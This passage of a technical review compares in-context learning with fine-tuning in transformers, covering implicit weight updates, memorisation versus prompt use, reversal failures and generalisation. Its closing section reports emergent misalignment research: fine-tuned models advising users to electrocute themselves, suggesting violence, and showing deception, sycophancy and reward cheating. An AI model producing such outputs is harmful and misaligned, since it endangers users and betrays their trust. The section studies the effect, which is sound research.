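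For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and suppose the context shifts the attention output from a = (1, 0) to a_C = (1, 2). Then ΔW is zero except for a 2 in the lower left corner, and W + ΔW turns (1, 0) into (1, 2) as required. Suppose a different query with the same context gives a = (0, 1). The old ΔW has no effect on this vector, even if the context should change the answer. The new query needs its own ΔW because both a and a_C depend on the query.

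This is the main difference from fine-tuning, which stores one change and applies it to every later query. The change in the theorem is a mathematical equivalent that the computer never calculates or saves. If the context doesn't affect the attention output, a_C equals a and ΔW is zero. Deleting the context removes the change. Dherin and colleagues approximated the effect of a context with a single fixed ΔW by fitting it to many queries, but they tried this only on a one-layer network that fitted linear rules.

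Real transformers also have connections that carry the attention output around the feed-forward block. Reproducing the context's effect exactly then requires adding a vector to the block's output as well as changing its weights, and each layer needs its own pair of changes. In a ten-layer network trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context matched those with the changed weights to about one part in a million.

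The theorem holds even for a network with random weights, which learns nothing useful from its prompt, so it can't explain why trained networks learn well. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the changes caused by successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is a matter of algebra. Any series of weight changes fits that description if the loss can be different at every step. Their experiments give stronger evidence. On linear regression, the implicit weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

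### Do language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

The networks in these experiments trained only on regression problems or simple classification, whereas language models train on text. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that language models nevertheless learn from prompts by "implicit finetuning". Their claim goes further than the regression results, in which the network fits a small inner model held in its activations, because they compare the prompt's effect to an update of the language model's own weights.

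Their theoretical argument removes the softmax from attention and regroups the multiplication, as in the worked example. The examples in a prompt then have the same effect on the output as adding a matrix ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ to the attention weights, where vᵢ and kᵢ are the values and keys of the examples' tokens. A gradient update also has this form, with prediction errors in place of the values. But the algebra doesn't show that a language model's values behave like prediction errors, or that adding ΔW reduces any loss.

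Dai and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They gave each model up to 32 labelled examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and tested it on six classification tasks. Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. This overlap is less impressive where prompting was accurate on the whole test set. On one set of film reviews, for example, the smaller model when prompted was right on 92.7% of all reviews and on 91.8% of those that fine-tuning corrected. Fine-tuning was right on 73.9% of all reviews in that set.

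Dai and colleagues' other evidence was that prompting and fine-tuning shifted the models' attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average similarity was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) showed that this measure is unreliable. Because Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs before comparing them, two large, unrelated random shifts could score 0.25. With the rescaling removed, models with no training at all scored about as high as trained ones. Untrained models can't learn from prompts, so the similarity can't be a sign of in-context learning. Trained models did score higher on three of five tasks in a corrected comparison of attention patterns, so a looser resemblance is still possible.

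Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, the change in each layer depends only on earlier layers, while in fine-tuning each layer's gradient also depends on later ones. They designed a version of gradient descent that trains each layer without information from later ones. It resembled in-context learning more closely on most tasks, but the similarity was still low.

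Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent but question whether this supports the claim that pretraining on text produces such weights. For instance, in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the weights in von Oswald and colleagues' proof would require query and key matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are much less sparse. This is evidence against that particular construction, though other weights could also carry out gradient descent.

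Shen and colleagues' objection from order applies more widely. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but a language model's predictions depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. Gradient descent does depend on order when it updates on one example at a time, so they tested that too. With eight news articles in ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's predictions varied considerably more when the articles were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them. The objection is less decisive against gradient descent on an inner model, because a transformer's representation of each example already depends on the examples before it. Even a perfect batch step on those representations could give different results for different orders.

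Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's ten most likely next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The gap remained when they tried to imitate an update to an inner model by fine-tuning only one matrix in a single layer. They couldn't test every part of the network that might contain such a model, and they conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

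The evidence is against the claim that prompting a model has the same effect as fine-tuning it on the prompt's contents. The weaker claim, that language models run something like gradient descent on an inner model, is unresolved. The evidence against the stronger claim matters more for predicting behaviour, because it means that a fine-tuning test can't replace a test of prompting. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on eight labelled news articles, it classified 42% of new articles correctly. Fine-tuning on 512 articles raised this to 69%, which is comparable to what prompting achieved with far fewer.

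## When a model uses the prompt and when it relies on memorised answers

A model can often answer a question from its prompt or from its weights. When both lead to the same answer, the output doesn't show which one the model used, so researchers write prompts that support a different answer from the one stored in the weights.

### Prompts that contradict the weights

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) illustrates the test with vocabulary. Suppose a learner has often seen that the French word "chat" means "cat". The learner is then shown a list of word pairs that includes "chat: kitty" and asked what "chat" means. It can answer "cat" from memory or "kitty" from the list, and neither is wrong. Wei and colleagues' film reviews with flipped labels are the same kind of test.

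When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a model leans each way. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, compare the model's output with the answer that the prompt implies and with the answer that training implies. If the two errors are E_prompt and E_weights, the score is

S = E_weights / (E_prompt + E_weights)

Suppose the prompt implies 1, training implies 0, and the model outputs 0.9. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, so S is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. A score of 1 means the model followed the prompt completely, and 0 means it followed its weights. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the model may have blended the two answers or given a different answer that is equally far from both.

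A conflict test shows which source a model follows when the prompt and its memorised answers disagree. Many experiments measure only whether a model can use each source when the other doesn't help. Stephanie Chan and colleagues mainly did this in their 2022 work on handwritten characters, because their in-context test used characters the network had never seen. They got similar results with familiar characters whose labels they had reassigned to 0 and 1, but they scored only the network's choice between those two labels, so the memorised label was rarely an available answer.

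### Which training data favour each strategy

The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 handwritten examples of each. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the label. In "bursty" training sequences, the queried character appeared three times among the eight labelled examples, so the network could copy the label from there instead. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not succeed by picking the most common label.

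Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Language is also bursty. A local politician's surname, for example, may appear ten times in one news article and in almost no others. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored copies, had the same effect. This was only partly because each character appeared less often in the larger sets. Even after the same number of exposures per character, a network trained on 1,600 characters memorised them much more slowly than one trained on fewer. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many rare characters.

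In-context learning also increased when each character had several possible labels, with one used consistently within a sequence. Words such as "bank" similarly have several meanings but usually keep one within a document. To the researchers' surprise, showing 20 different drawings of each character instead of one also increased in-context learning. The variation made the task harder, but it hampered memorising more than it hampered matching.

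Recurrent networks of the same size never learned from the context on these data. They can do so when every training problem requires it, as in the bandit experiments, but here they could memorise the answers instead.

In all of these experiments, one kind of learning improved at the expense of the other. Stephanie Chan and colleagues got both in one network by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the character of rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. All characters are equally common when α = 0, and the tenth most common appears a tenth as often as the most common when α = 1. With α = 1, networks memorised the ten most common characters and could still label new ones from the context. Steeper distributions eliminated in-context learning, and networks did not memorise the rare characters under any distribution. Word frequencies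 in many languages follow an exponent of about 1, which may explain why language models have both abilities. But the researchers warned that the best exponent might depend on how they trained the networks.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's experiments with 530 people and with transformers support that warning. Participants saw a ring of seven images and seven digits, with a copy of one image in the centre. The right answer was the digit three steps clockwise from the matching image. Nobody explained this rule, but they got feedback after each attempt, so they could either work out the rule or memorise a digit for each image.

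When all images were equally common, people scored 86% on new images, which required the rule, and 7% on questions they could answer only from memory. With an exponent of 4, these scores were 17% and 97%. Transformers showed the same reversal, and both people and transformers switched at an exponent of about 1. People's accuracy at the end of training was about the same in every group, so it could not be used to tell which strategy they had learned.

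Very few learners acquired both strategies, even at an exponent of 1. Across all exponents, 4% of people did well on both tests, and 7% of transformers scored above chance on both, though poorly. These transformers had only two attention layers with one head each, while Stephanie Chan and colleagues used 12 layers, which may explain why their results differ. When half of the questions used equally common images and half came from a skewed set with an exponent of 2, 62% of transformers and 34% of people did well on both tests. Learning both strategies therefore seems to require some heavily repeated items and many rare ones, which a Zipf distribution doesn't always provide in the right proportions.

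### How many tasks a network needs

The same trade-off appears when researchers vary the number of whole tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a fixed list of regression rules, varying the length of the list but not the total number of training sequences. With up to about 64 rules, the networks behaved like Wurgaft and colleagues' memorising predictor and failed on new rules. With enough rules, they could solve new ones too, and for small networks this change came at about 2,900 rules. Beyond that, the small networks' learning curves resembled those of a network trained on an unlimited supply of rules.

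A memorising predictor of this kind uses the prompt only to identify which stored rule applies. "Memorised answers" therefore range from a fixed reply that does not depend on the prompt to a stored task that the prompt selects.

Gibson and colleagues trained networks to predict sequences of symbols generated from sets of odds, and found two thresholds in the number of sets. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 sets memorised them and never generalised to new ones. Above that number, networks generalised at first but later memorised. The time before they memorised rose so steeply with the number of sets that Gibson and colleagues expect networks trained on more than about 7,000 to keep generalising indefinitely. They estimated this second threshold by extrapolation, because a network that hasn't yet memorised its data might still do so later.

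The researchers attribute the higher threshold to the network's capacity to store sets of odds, and the lower one to competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Whichever becomes useful first gets more of the later gradient updates, which slows the other down. Near 94 sets, some networks generalised early and others never did, although they differed only in their random starting weights. The lower threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed learning in the generalising circuit, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorising by telling the network which set of odds was in use.

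### In-context learning can fade while the loss falls

Stephanie Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks in the same set-up for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked some time after step 500,000, then gradually disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly rose. The training loss kept falling throughout.

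Singh and colleagues saw this fading, called transience, even when every training sequence was bursty, so the network could have answered every question by copying from the context. Transience isn't surprising when some training questions have no relevant example in the context, because the network must memorise those answers anyway. Deeper networks didn't consistently keep in-context learning for longer. More characters made the decline gentler, and a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 delayed the peak and slowed the decline that followed. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared.

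A developer who watched only the training loss would see steady improvement while the model became less responsive to new information in its prompts. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend measuring in-context learning throughout training. They suggest that it may sometimes be better to stop training while the loss is still falling.

### Why one strategy replaces another

Bryan Chan and colleagues explain the change with a model that has two predictors and a gate:

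f = a·g + (1 − a)·h

Here g uses only the question and gives a memorised answer. The other predictor, h, averages the labels in the prompt, giving the most weight to examples that resemble the question. The gate a lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for every input. It shifts towards whichever predictor has had the lower loss on that input.

The memorised answer improves with repetition. If there are C possible labels and the network has trained on the same question n times, the expected loss from not yet knowing the right probabilities is roughly

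((C − 1)/2) × (ln n)/n

With ten labels, this comes to about 1.04 after 10 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The loss of h doesn't shrink this way, because irrelevant examples in the prompt always get some of the weight. The model therefore uses the prompt for questions that were rare in training, and shifts to memorised answers as training examples of a question accumulate. According to this account, prompts lose their influence question by question, starting with the questions most common in training.

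As the account predicts, a small transformer trained on five common and five rare classes stopped using the context for the common classes sooner than for the rare ones, so for a while it used both strategies. When the researchers added enough noise to the inputs, memorised answers stayed unreliable and in-context learning never faded.

Bryan Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't settle the case in which both strategies could do equally well, including the fully bursty training of 2023. To explain this case, Singh and colleagues suggest that matching is never perfect because softmax gives every example in the context a positive weight, which leaves a small loss that memorising can remove. If so, the two strategies aren't equal and the gate's logic still applies, but nobody had tested the idea when they proposed it.

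The gate model treats the two predictors as separate. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that they can share components. Their two-layer networks saw two labelled characters and then had to label a third. After in-context learning had faded, the networks scored barely above chance if neither the queried character nor its label was in the context. If the right label was there but attached to the wrong character, they scored 98.7%. The networks were using memory to choose among the labels in the context, a hybrid strategy that the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning.

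Testing for memorised answers by removing them from the prompt would miss the hybrid, because the networks would appear to have memorised almost nothing. A conflict test, in which the prompt contradicts the training labels, does detect it. For example, when training had paired two characters with the labels 24 and 25 and the context swapped them, networks early in training gave the swapped labels, while networks later in training gave the trained ones.

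In-context learning in these networks relied on an induction circuit, which needs heads in both layers. Singh and colleagues found that when the hybrid took over, the second-layer heads hardly changed, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. To check this, they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network. The swap had little effect on the behaviour of versions saved after the initial stage of training. When they held the first layer fixed partway through training, the network's behaviour also stopped changing.

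The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer while sharing the second. In this set-up, in-context learning couldn't form quickly on its own. It needed second-layer heads that formed as the hybrid slowly developed. This explains why in-context learning appeared at all, even though training ultimately favoured another strategy.

Wurgaft and colleagues offer a more general explanation by turning their trade-off between loss and complexity into a formula. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor over the generalising one are

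η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data than the generalising predictor's, and ΔK is how much more complex the memorising predictor is, after a fitted rescaling. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data and measuring the compressed size. The constants γ and α describe how fast evidence accumulates, and this α is unrelated to the Zipf exponent. Early in training, ΔK dominates and the network follows the simpler, generalising predictor. As N grows, the loss term becomes larger than ΔK and the network shifts to memorising.

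Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = (ΔK / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the time to the switch. More tasks make memorising more complex, which delays the switch. In the experiments, the time to the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. If the two predictors give nearly the same answers, ΔL approaches zero and the switch may never happen.

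With only three fitted constants in each setting, the formula closely predicted the outputs of networks throughout training. It also led Wurgaft and colleagues to dispute a finding from Raventós and colleagues' 2023 regression study that, with enough tasks, further training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, though the drift may be too slow to matter in practice.

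The race that Gibson and colleagues describe is harder to fit into this account. Slowing one circuit changed which strategy won, even though the loss and complexity of the two predictors stayed the same. Explaining this result with the formula would require refitting its constants, so the formula is better for describing a training run than for predicting the effect of a new training method.

### When memorising comes first

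Ku and colleagues borrow an idea from evolutionary biology. Water fleas grow a protective helmet only when they detect chemicals released by predators. This flexibility suits changing conditions. If conditions stay the same for many generations, evolution can fix a trait so that it appears without any cue. By analogy, networks should rely on their weights when the right answers stay the same throughout training, and on prompts when the answers keep changing and the prompts are reliable.

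They tested this on Omniglot labels and on sine waves, varying how quickly the right answers changed during training and how accurate the examples in the prompt were. After 50,000 steps, the networks mostly matched the prediction, but they still relied strongly on the prompt when Omniglot labels were fixed and the examples were perfectly accurate. This may be because using the prompt is easy for a network, because memorising over a thousand characters is hard, or because training was too short, since the decline came late in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

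The two tasks also produced opposite sequences, so either strategy can be transient. With stable Omniglot labels, networks first used the prompt and later switched to memorised answers. When sine waves changed moderately from step to step, networks first relied on their weights and only later learned to use the prompt.

Ku and colleagues explain the order by how hard each strategy is to learn. A network can learn one slowly changing curve fairly easily, but fitting a new curve from ten points requires a more complex mechanism. For Omniglot, learning to match characters is easier than memorising all their labels. They estimated the difficulty of each strategy from the loss that a network accumulates while it learns, and found that networks learned the easier strategy first in both tasks. When they drastically reduced the number of Omniglot characters, memorising became easier than matching,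 and the networks began with memorised answers instead.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculated how much an early memorised answer holds back in-context learning. Suppose that most words have a usual partner, as "Alan" is often followed by "Turing". Let r be the share of questions about rare words with no memorised partner, and v the share of questions about common words in which the usual partner is wrong, as when the text is about the mathematician Alan Baker. Once a network has memorised the usual partners, the gradient for in-context learning shrinks to about

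r + (1 − r)v

of its former size. If r is 0.1 and v is 0.05, this is 0.145, so in-context learning gets less than 15% of the training signal it would otherwise have had. The network already answers the remaining questions correctly, so they produce almost no gradient. If the relevant pair appears b times in the context, the signal for in-context learning grows about b times.

The formula accounts for three of the effects that Stephanie Chan and colleagues observed, because rare items raise r, changing meanings raise v and burstiness raises b. Musat and colleagues prove the formula for simplified transformers without feed-forward blocks. It becomes exact only when the vocabulary is large and the answers are fully memorised.

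### Setting the balance on purpose

Developers usually want a model that remembers common facts and also uses new information from its prompt. Several methods can preserve in-context learning, but some of them weaken the model's recall of memorised facts.

Singh and colleagues used L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A moderate penalty kept in-context learning from fading throughout training, probably because the matching circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers. These networks memorised little or nothing. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning still faded.

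The researchers also penalised parts of the network separately. Penalising the feed-forward blocks or the image encoder helped to preserve in-context learning, but penalising the attention blocks didn't. This fits with other evidence that transformers store facts mainly in their feed-forward blocks. It may also explain why two findings about network size seem to conflict. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feed-forward blocks led to more memorising, while Singh and colleagues found that larger embeddings, the vectors that carry information through the network, slowed the loss of in-context learning. Wider feed-forward blocks add room for memorised answers, whereas larger embeddings may reduce the competition for space between the two strategies.

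*Dual Process Learning* (2024) tests a method that resets the input embeddings, the vectors a model stores for each token. "Active forgetting" resets these vectors repeatedly during training. The model can't build up knowledge about particular tokens, so it has to learn rules that work for any token, including ones it has never seen. However, it also can't store useful facts in its embeddings. "Temporary forgetting" solves this by resetting the embeddings every k steps during the first part of training and then letting them train normally.

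The paper also tests temporary forgetting on a very skewed token distribution, with a Zipf exponent of 3. With ordinary training, the model memorised common tokens but performed at chance on unseen ones. With temporary forgetting, it still remembered the common tokens and did significantly better on unseen ones.

Changing the data can have a similar effect. A mixture of common and rare images taught both strategies to most of Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers. Showing the data in a particular order helped people but not transformers. People who saw the varied images first were better at applying the rule than those who saw the repetitive images first, and they remembered individual images equally well. Transformers forgot their first strategy while learning the second, whichever came first, so mixing the two kinds of data throughout training worked better for them.

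Small details of the data can also matter. In the networks that developed the hybrid strategy, the query and its match in the context were usually different drawings of the same character. When Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, the hybrid strategy lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning lasted.

### From small networks to full-scale pretraining

Most of these results come from networks with two to 12 layers, trained on characters or artificial sequences. The clearest evidence from a full language model is a small fine-tuning experiment. Bryan Chan and colleagues trained Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live, such as "Where does Kaitlyn live?", with the answer "Kingston". They then asked the questions again with a statement that the person lived elsewhere, for example in the invented city of Kjheergg.

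Before fine-tuning, the model always answered from the prompt. Afterwards, it sometimes gave the memorised city instead. Even when it followed the prompt, the memorised answer had become more probable. Memorising a fact can therefore make a language model less likely to follow a prompt that corrects that fact, and eight examples were enough to show this effect. But the experiment doesn't show that the model became worse at learning from prompts about other subjects, or that the same thing happens in pretraining.

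To make the data more like language, Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token embeddings from LLaMA models, grouped into 3,200 classes. Whenever in-context learning appeared in networks trained on these data, it later faded, sooner than it had with the drawings. The task was still to match items with labels, though, and the networks weren't trained on text.

Large language models don't seem to have suffered a general loss of in-context learning so far. The largest models that Wei and colleagues tested were more likely than small ones to follow flipped labels, and GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The experiments on small networks suggest some reasons. Text contains bursts of rare words, words with changing meanings and a huge variety of tasks, all of which favour or prolong in-context learning. Developers also commonly train large models with weight decay,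 which works much like L2 regularisation. The small networks were trained on the same 32,000 drawings over millions of steps, while most passages in a pretraining set recur far less often.

The thresholds measured in small networks don't transfer directly to large language models. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a pretraining set the way Raventós and colleagues counted regression rules, so a developer can't use a figure such as 2,900 to judge whether a language model's training data is varied enough. Larger models can also memorise more, which would raise the number of tasks required.

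The gate account suggests a narrower risk for language models, in which prompts lose influence only over facts that training repeats very often. An average score across many tasks could miss this, so developers would need to run conflict tests on facts that were common in training as well as on rare ones, and repeat them as training continues. Singh and colleagues note that the risk may grow as developers train small models on more data, sometimes with repetition, to make them cheaper to run.

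## What models conclude from the same material in a prompt and in training

A model can draw different conclusions from the same material depending on whether it is in the prompt or the training data, even when the model learns it both ways. Researchers can test for this by asking questions that go beyond what the material states. The differences affect what a model infers from new facts and how much narrow examples change its general character.

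### Facts that work in one direction

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can complete it when given her name, but usually fails when asked who directed the film. Berglund and colleagues, who invented Barrington and other celebrities for their tests, called this failure the reversal curse.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) used these celebrities and other invented material to compare fine-tuning with prompting. The researchers either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. For each test question, they compared the probability the model gave the right answer with those it gave several wrong ones. Pretraining couldn't supply the answers, and the model scored close to chance without fine-tuning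 or the documents in its prompt.

With all the celebrity documents in its prompt, the model answered nearly every reversed question correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, well below the 25% expected from picking at random among the four names. The training data also included celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names. Its near-zero score therefore reflects a learned tendency to give certain names as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

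Prompting had a smaller advantage on other material. One set tested whether a model given comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" knew that glon are less dangerous than femp. Another tested syllogisms, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning produced some correct conclusions on the syllogisms, perhaps because simple word association gives the right answer for certain ones, but prompting still did much better.

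The most realistic set described 110 categories of animals and objects, keeping real-world relationships but replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this set, and prompting was only moderately better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the fine-tuned model another way to reach the answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" might work out that eagles are birds from a separate statement that eagles have wings. The hardest test used categories for which the documents stated only the larger category they belonged to. The model had to infer all their other properties from that, and prompting barely helped.

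Prompting also had a drawback, because the model became less accurate as the prompt grew longer. For the largest sets, the researchers therefore gave it only an eighth of the documents, relying on the repetition among documents to cover what they left out.

Because the model could draw many of these conclusions from its prompt, the researchers had it write them down and added the results to the training data. In one method, they asked the model to rephrase and reverse single sentences. In another, they showed it the whole training set and asked for conclusions linking one document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals and better than prompting on many of the other tests. The extra computation happens before deployment, so the model can later answer without the documents in its prompt.

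### What training leaves out

Gemini could reverse a fact in its prompt, so its failure after fine-tuning wasn't a lack of reasoning ability. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) explains such failures by what the training task required. The term comes from experiments with rats in mazes. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores any food it passes, but when it returns to the maze hungry, it hurries to where the food was. It learned something it had no use for at the time. The paper argues that neural networks mostly fail to do this when they learn through their weights.

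Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" prepares a model to answer "Who did Plato teach?", because that question also requires it to produce "Aristotle" after "Plato". It doesn't prepare the model to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", even if the model has learned to answer questions of that form from other training. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use that skill to answer the second question. The same explanation applies to models that learn a fact in one language and can't use it in another.

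Lampinen and colleagues propose retrieval as a remedy, which means storing the original documents and putting the relevant one back in the prompt when a question calls for it. This improved performance on many of their tests, but an oracle supplied the relevant material, so the results show what ideal retrieval could add. To learn to use the retrieved text, the networks also needed training examples in which earlier text helped predict later text. Unlike adding conclusions to the training data, retrieval doesn't require a developer to guess which conclusions someone will need.

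Other researchers have tried to remove the reversal curse by changing the training objective. In masked language modelling, a network fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. A developer can approximate this in an ordinary language model by showing it a sentence with some words hidden and training it to predict the complete sentence. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested both methods. The training data stated most facts in both directions but the test facts in only one. On the fictional celebrities, ordinary next-token training scored near zero, the approximation 45.0% and masked language modelling 86.4%. The last two figures come from different models, so they don't show which method is better.

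When the researchers never hid the name that came first in a fact during training, the model never had to predict that name, and its accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. The methods therefore seem to work by giving the model practice in the reverse direction.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the activations for a fact with those for its reversal, and found them far apart. A linear classifier couldn't reliably distinguish a fact and its reversal from certain other pairs of facts. They conclude that the network probably stores the two directions separately, although a linear classifier could miss a more complicated link between them. If they are right, a developer who corrects a model's answer in one direction may leave the old answer unchanged in the other.

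A failed reversal doesn't show that the information is missing from the weights. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure the value of a prompt or of fine-tuning as the number of bits it saves when the model predicts answers to new questions. On average,

gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The bits stored are the information about the answer in the context or the weights. Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as which labels are possible, which explains why random labels still helped in Min and colleagues' experiments. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one its stored information would allow.

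By this accounting, a complete failure to reverse facts can be a decoding loss. If a model can name the film that each director made, someone could find the director of any of those films by asking about each director in turn. The weights therefore hold enough information to answer the reversed question, even though the model doesn't answer it. Someone checking whether a fact is gone from the weights needs to ask about it in more than one direction.

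Prompts can also fail to bring out facts that a model has learned. The prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," requires a model to infer that the answer is a country, then recall the right one. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained small networks on an artificial version of this task with 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of attribute. In pretraining, filler words between subject and attribute indicated which kind came next. The networks learned the facts but scored near zero on prompts that paired subjects and attributes without filler words, like the one above.

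The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on such pairs for half of the subjects. Afterwards, the networks could also answer for the other half, although the fine-tuning had taught them nothing new about those subjects. They had learned to look up facts already in their weights. Fine-tuning that never mentions a fact may therefore fix a network's failure to recall it when prompted.

### New cases and old habits

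A model can also extend the same pattern differently depending on whether it learned the pattern in training or from a prompt. Suppose a learner sees that a red circle is a "dax", a red square is a "dax" and a blue square is a "wug", and must then name a blue circle. A learner that looks for a simple rule uses colour and chooses "wug". A learner that compares whole examples finds a tie, because the blue circle has the same colour as the "wug" and the same shape as one "dax".

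*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) ran an abstract version of this test on small transformers. The networks always followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training. When the examples were in the prompt, the networks chose the two labels equally often, as a learner comparing whole examples would. Further training on problems that required a rule made them follow rules in context too, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the difference.

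In tests with colour and shape words in the prompt, a language model with 70 billion weights followed rules to some extent, while one with 1 billion weights relied almost entirely on resemblance. The researchers didn't test how language models generalise from their weights, because that would have required control over the pretraining data.

These results are compatible with the reversal experiments, even though following a rule sounds more flexible than comparing examples. The blue circle is a new item, but the model has practiced that kind of question, whereas a reversal requires it to answer a new kind of question about something it has already seen. Models seem to generalize from training in the weights to new items better than to new questions. The latent learning account predicts this, because a trained network learns how to do its task on new inputs but not how to use those inputs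 for another task.

Learning from a prompt and learning from fine-tuning can give a model different tendencies even when they reach similar accuracy. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3 8B to label pairs of numbers "Baz" or "Rud", giving it the same examples either in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. The correct label depended on which side of a line the pair fell when plotted as a point. Accuracy improved at a similar rate with both methods.

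With the examples in its prompt, though, the model tended to judge pairs by which number was larger, even when the line had a different slope. This tendency was weaker after fine-tuning. When "Baz" and "Rud" examples strictly alternated in the prompt, the model continued the alternation and gave the same label to every new pair, whatever the numbers. Fine-tuning made the model more confident and pushed its activations for all pairs into two clusters, one per label. With prompting, the activations kept more detail about the numbers. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that losing this detail in fine-tuning could explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise less well from a few examples.

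### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told some users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a quick way to make money. Later experiments produced the effect with bad medical advice, with reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, and even with harmless data such as unpopular tastes in art and music.

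Domingues and colleagues count a harmful answer as emergent only if both the question and the harmful content lie outside the subject of the training data. A model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it has only learned its task. They also exclude bad answers that result from a loss of ability. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased.

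For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused the change, rather than the subject matter or fine-tuning itself. The researchers trained each combination only once, so small differences between models are less reliable.

There are several competing explanations for why the effects of the training spread so far. The training may strengthen a harmful persona that the model learned from text in pretraining. The model may infer something about the intentions behind the data. Or a broad change may be easier to learn through gradient descent than a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave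 clearly better behaviour on other subjects at a similar training loss. In most of the experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that the effect is uneven. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's activations on each of 822 test prompts and its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to test prompts that were closer to the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

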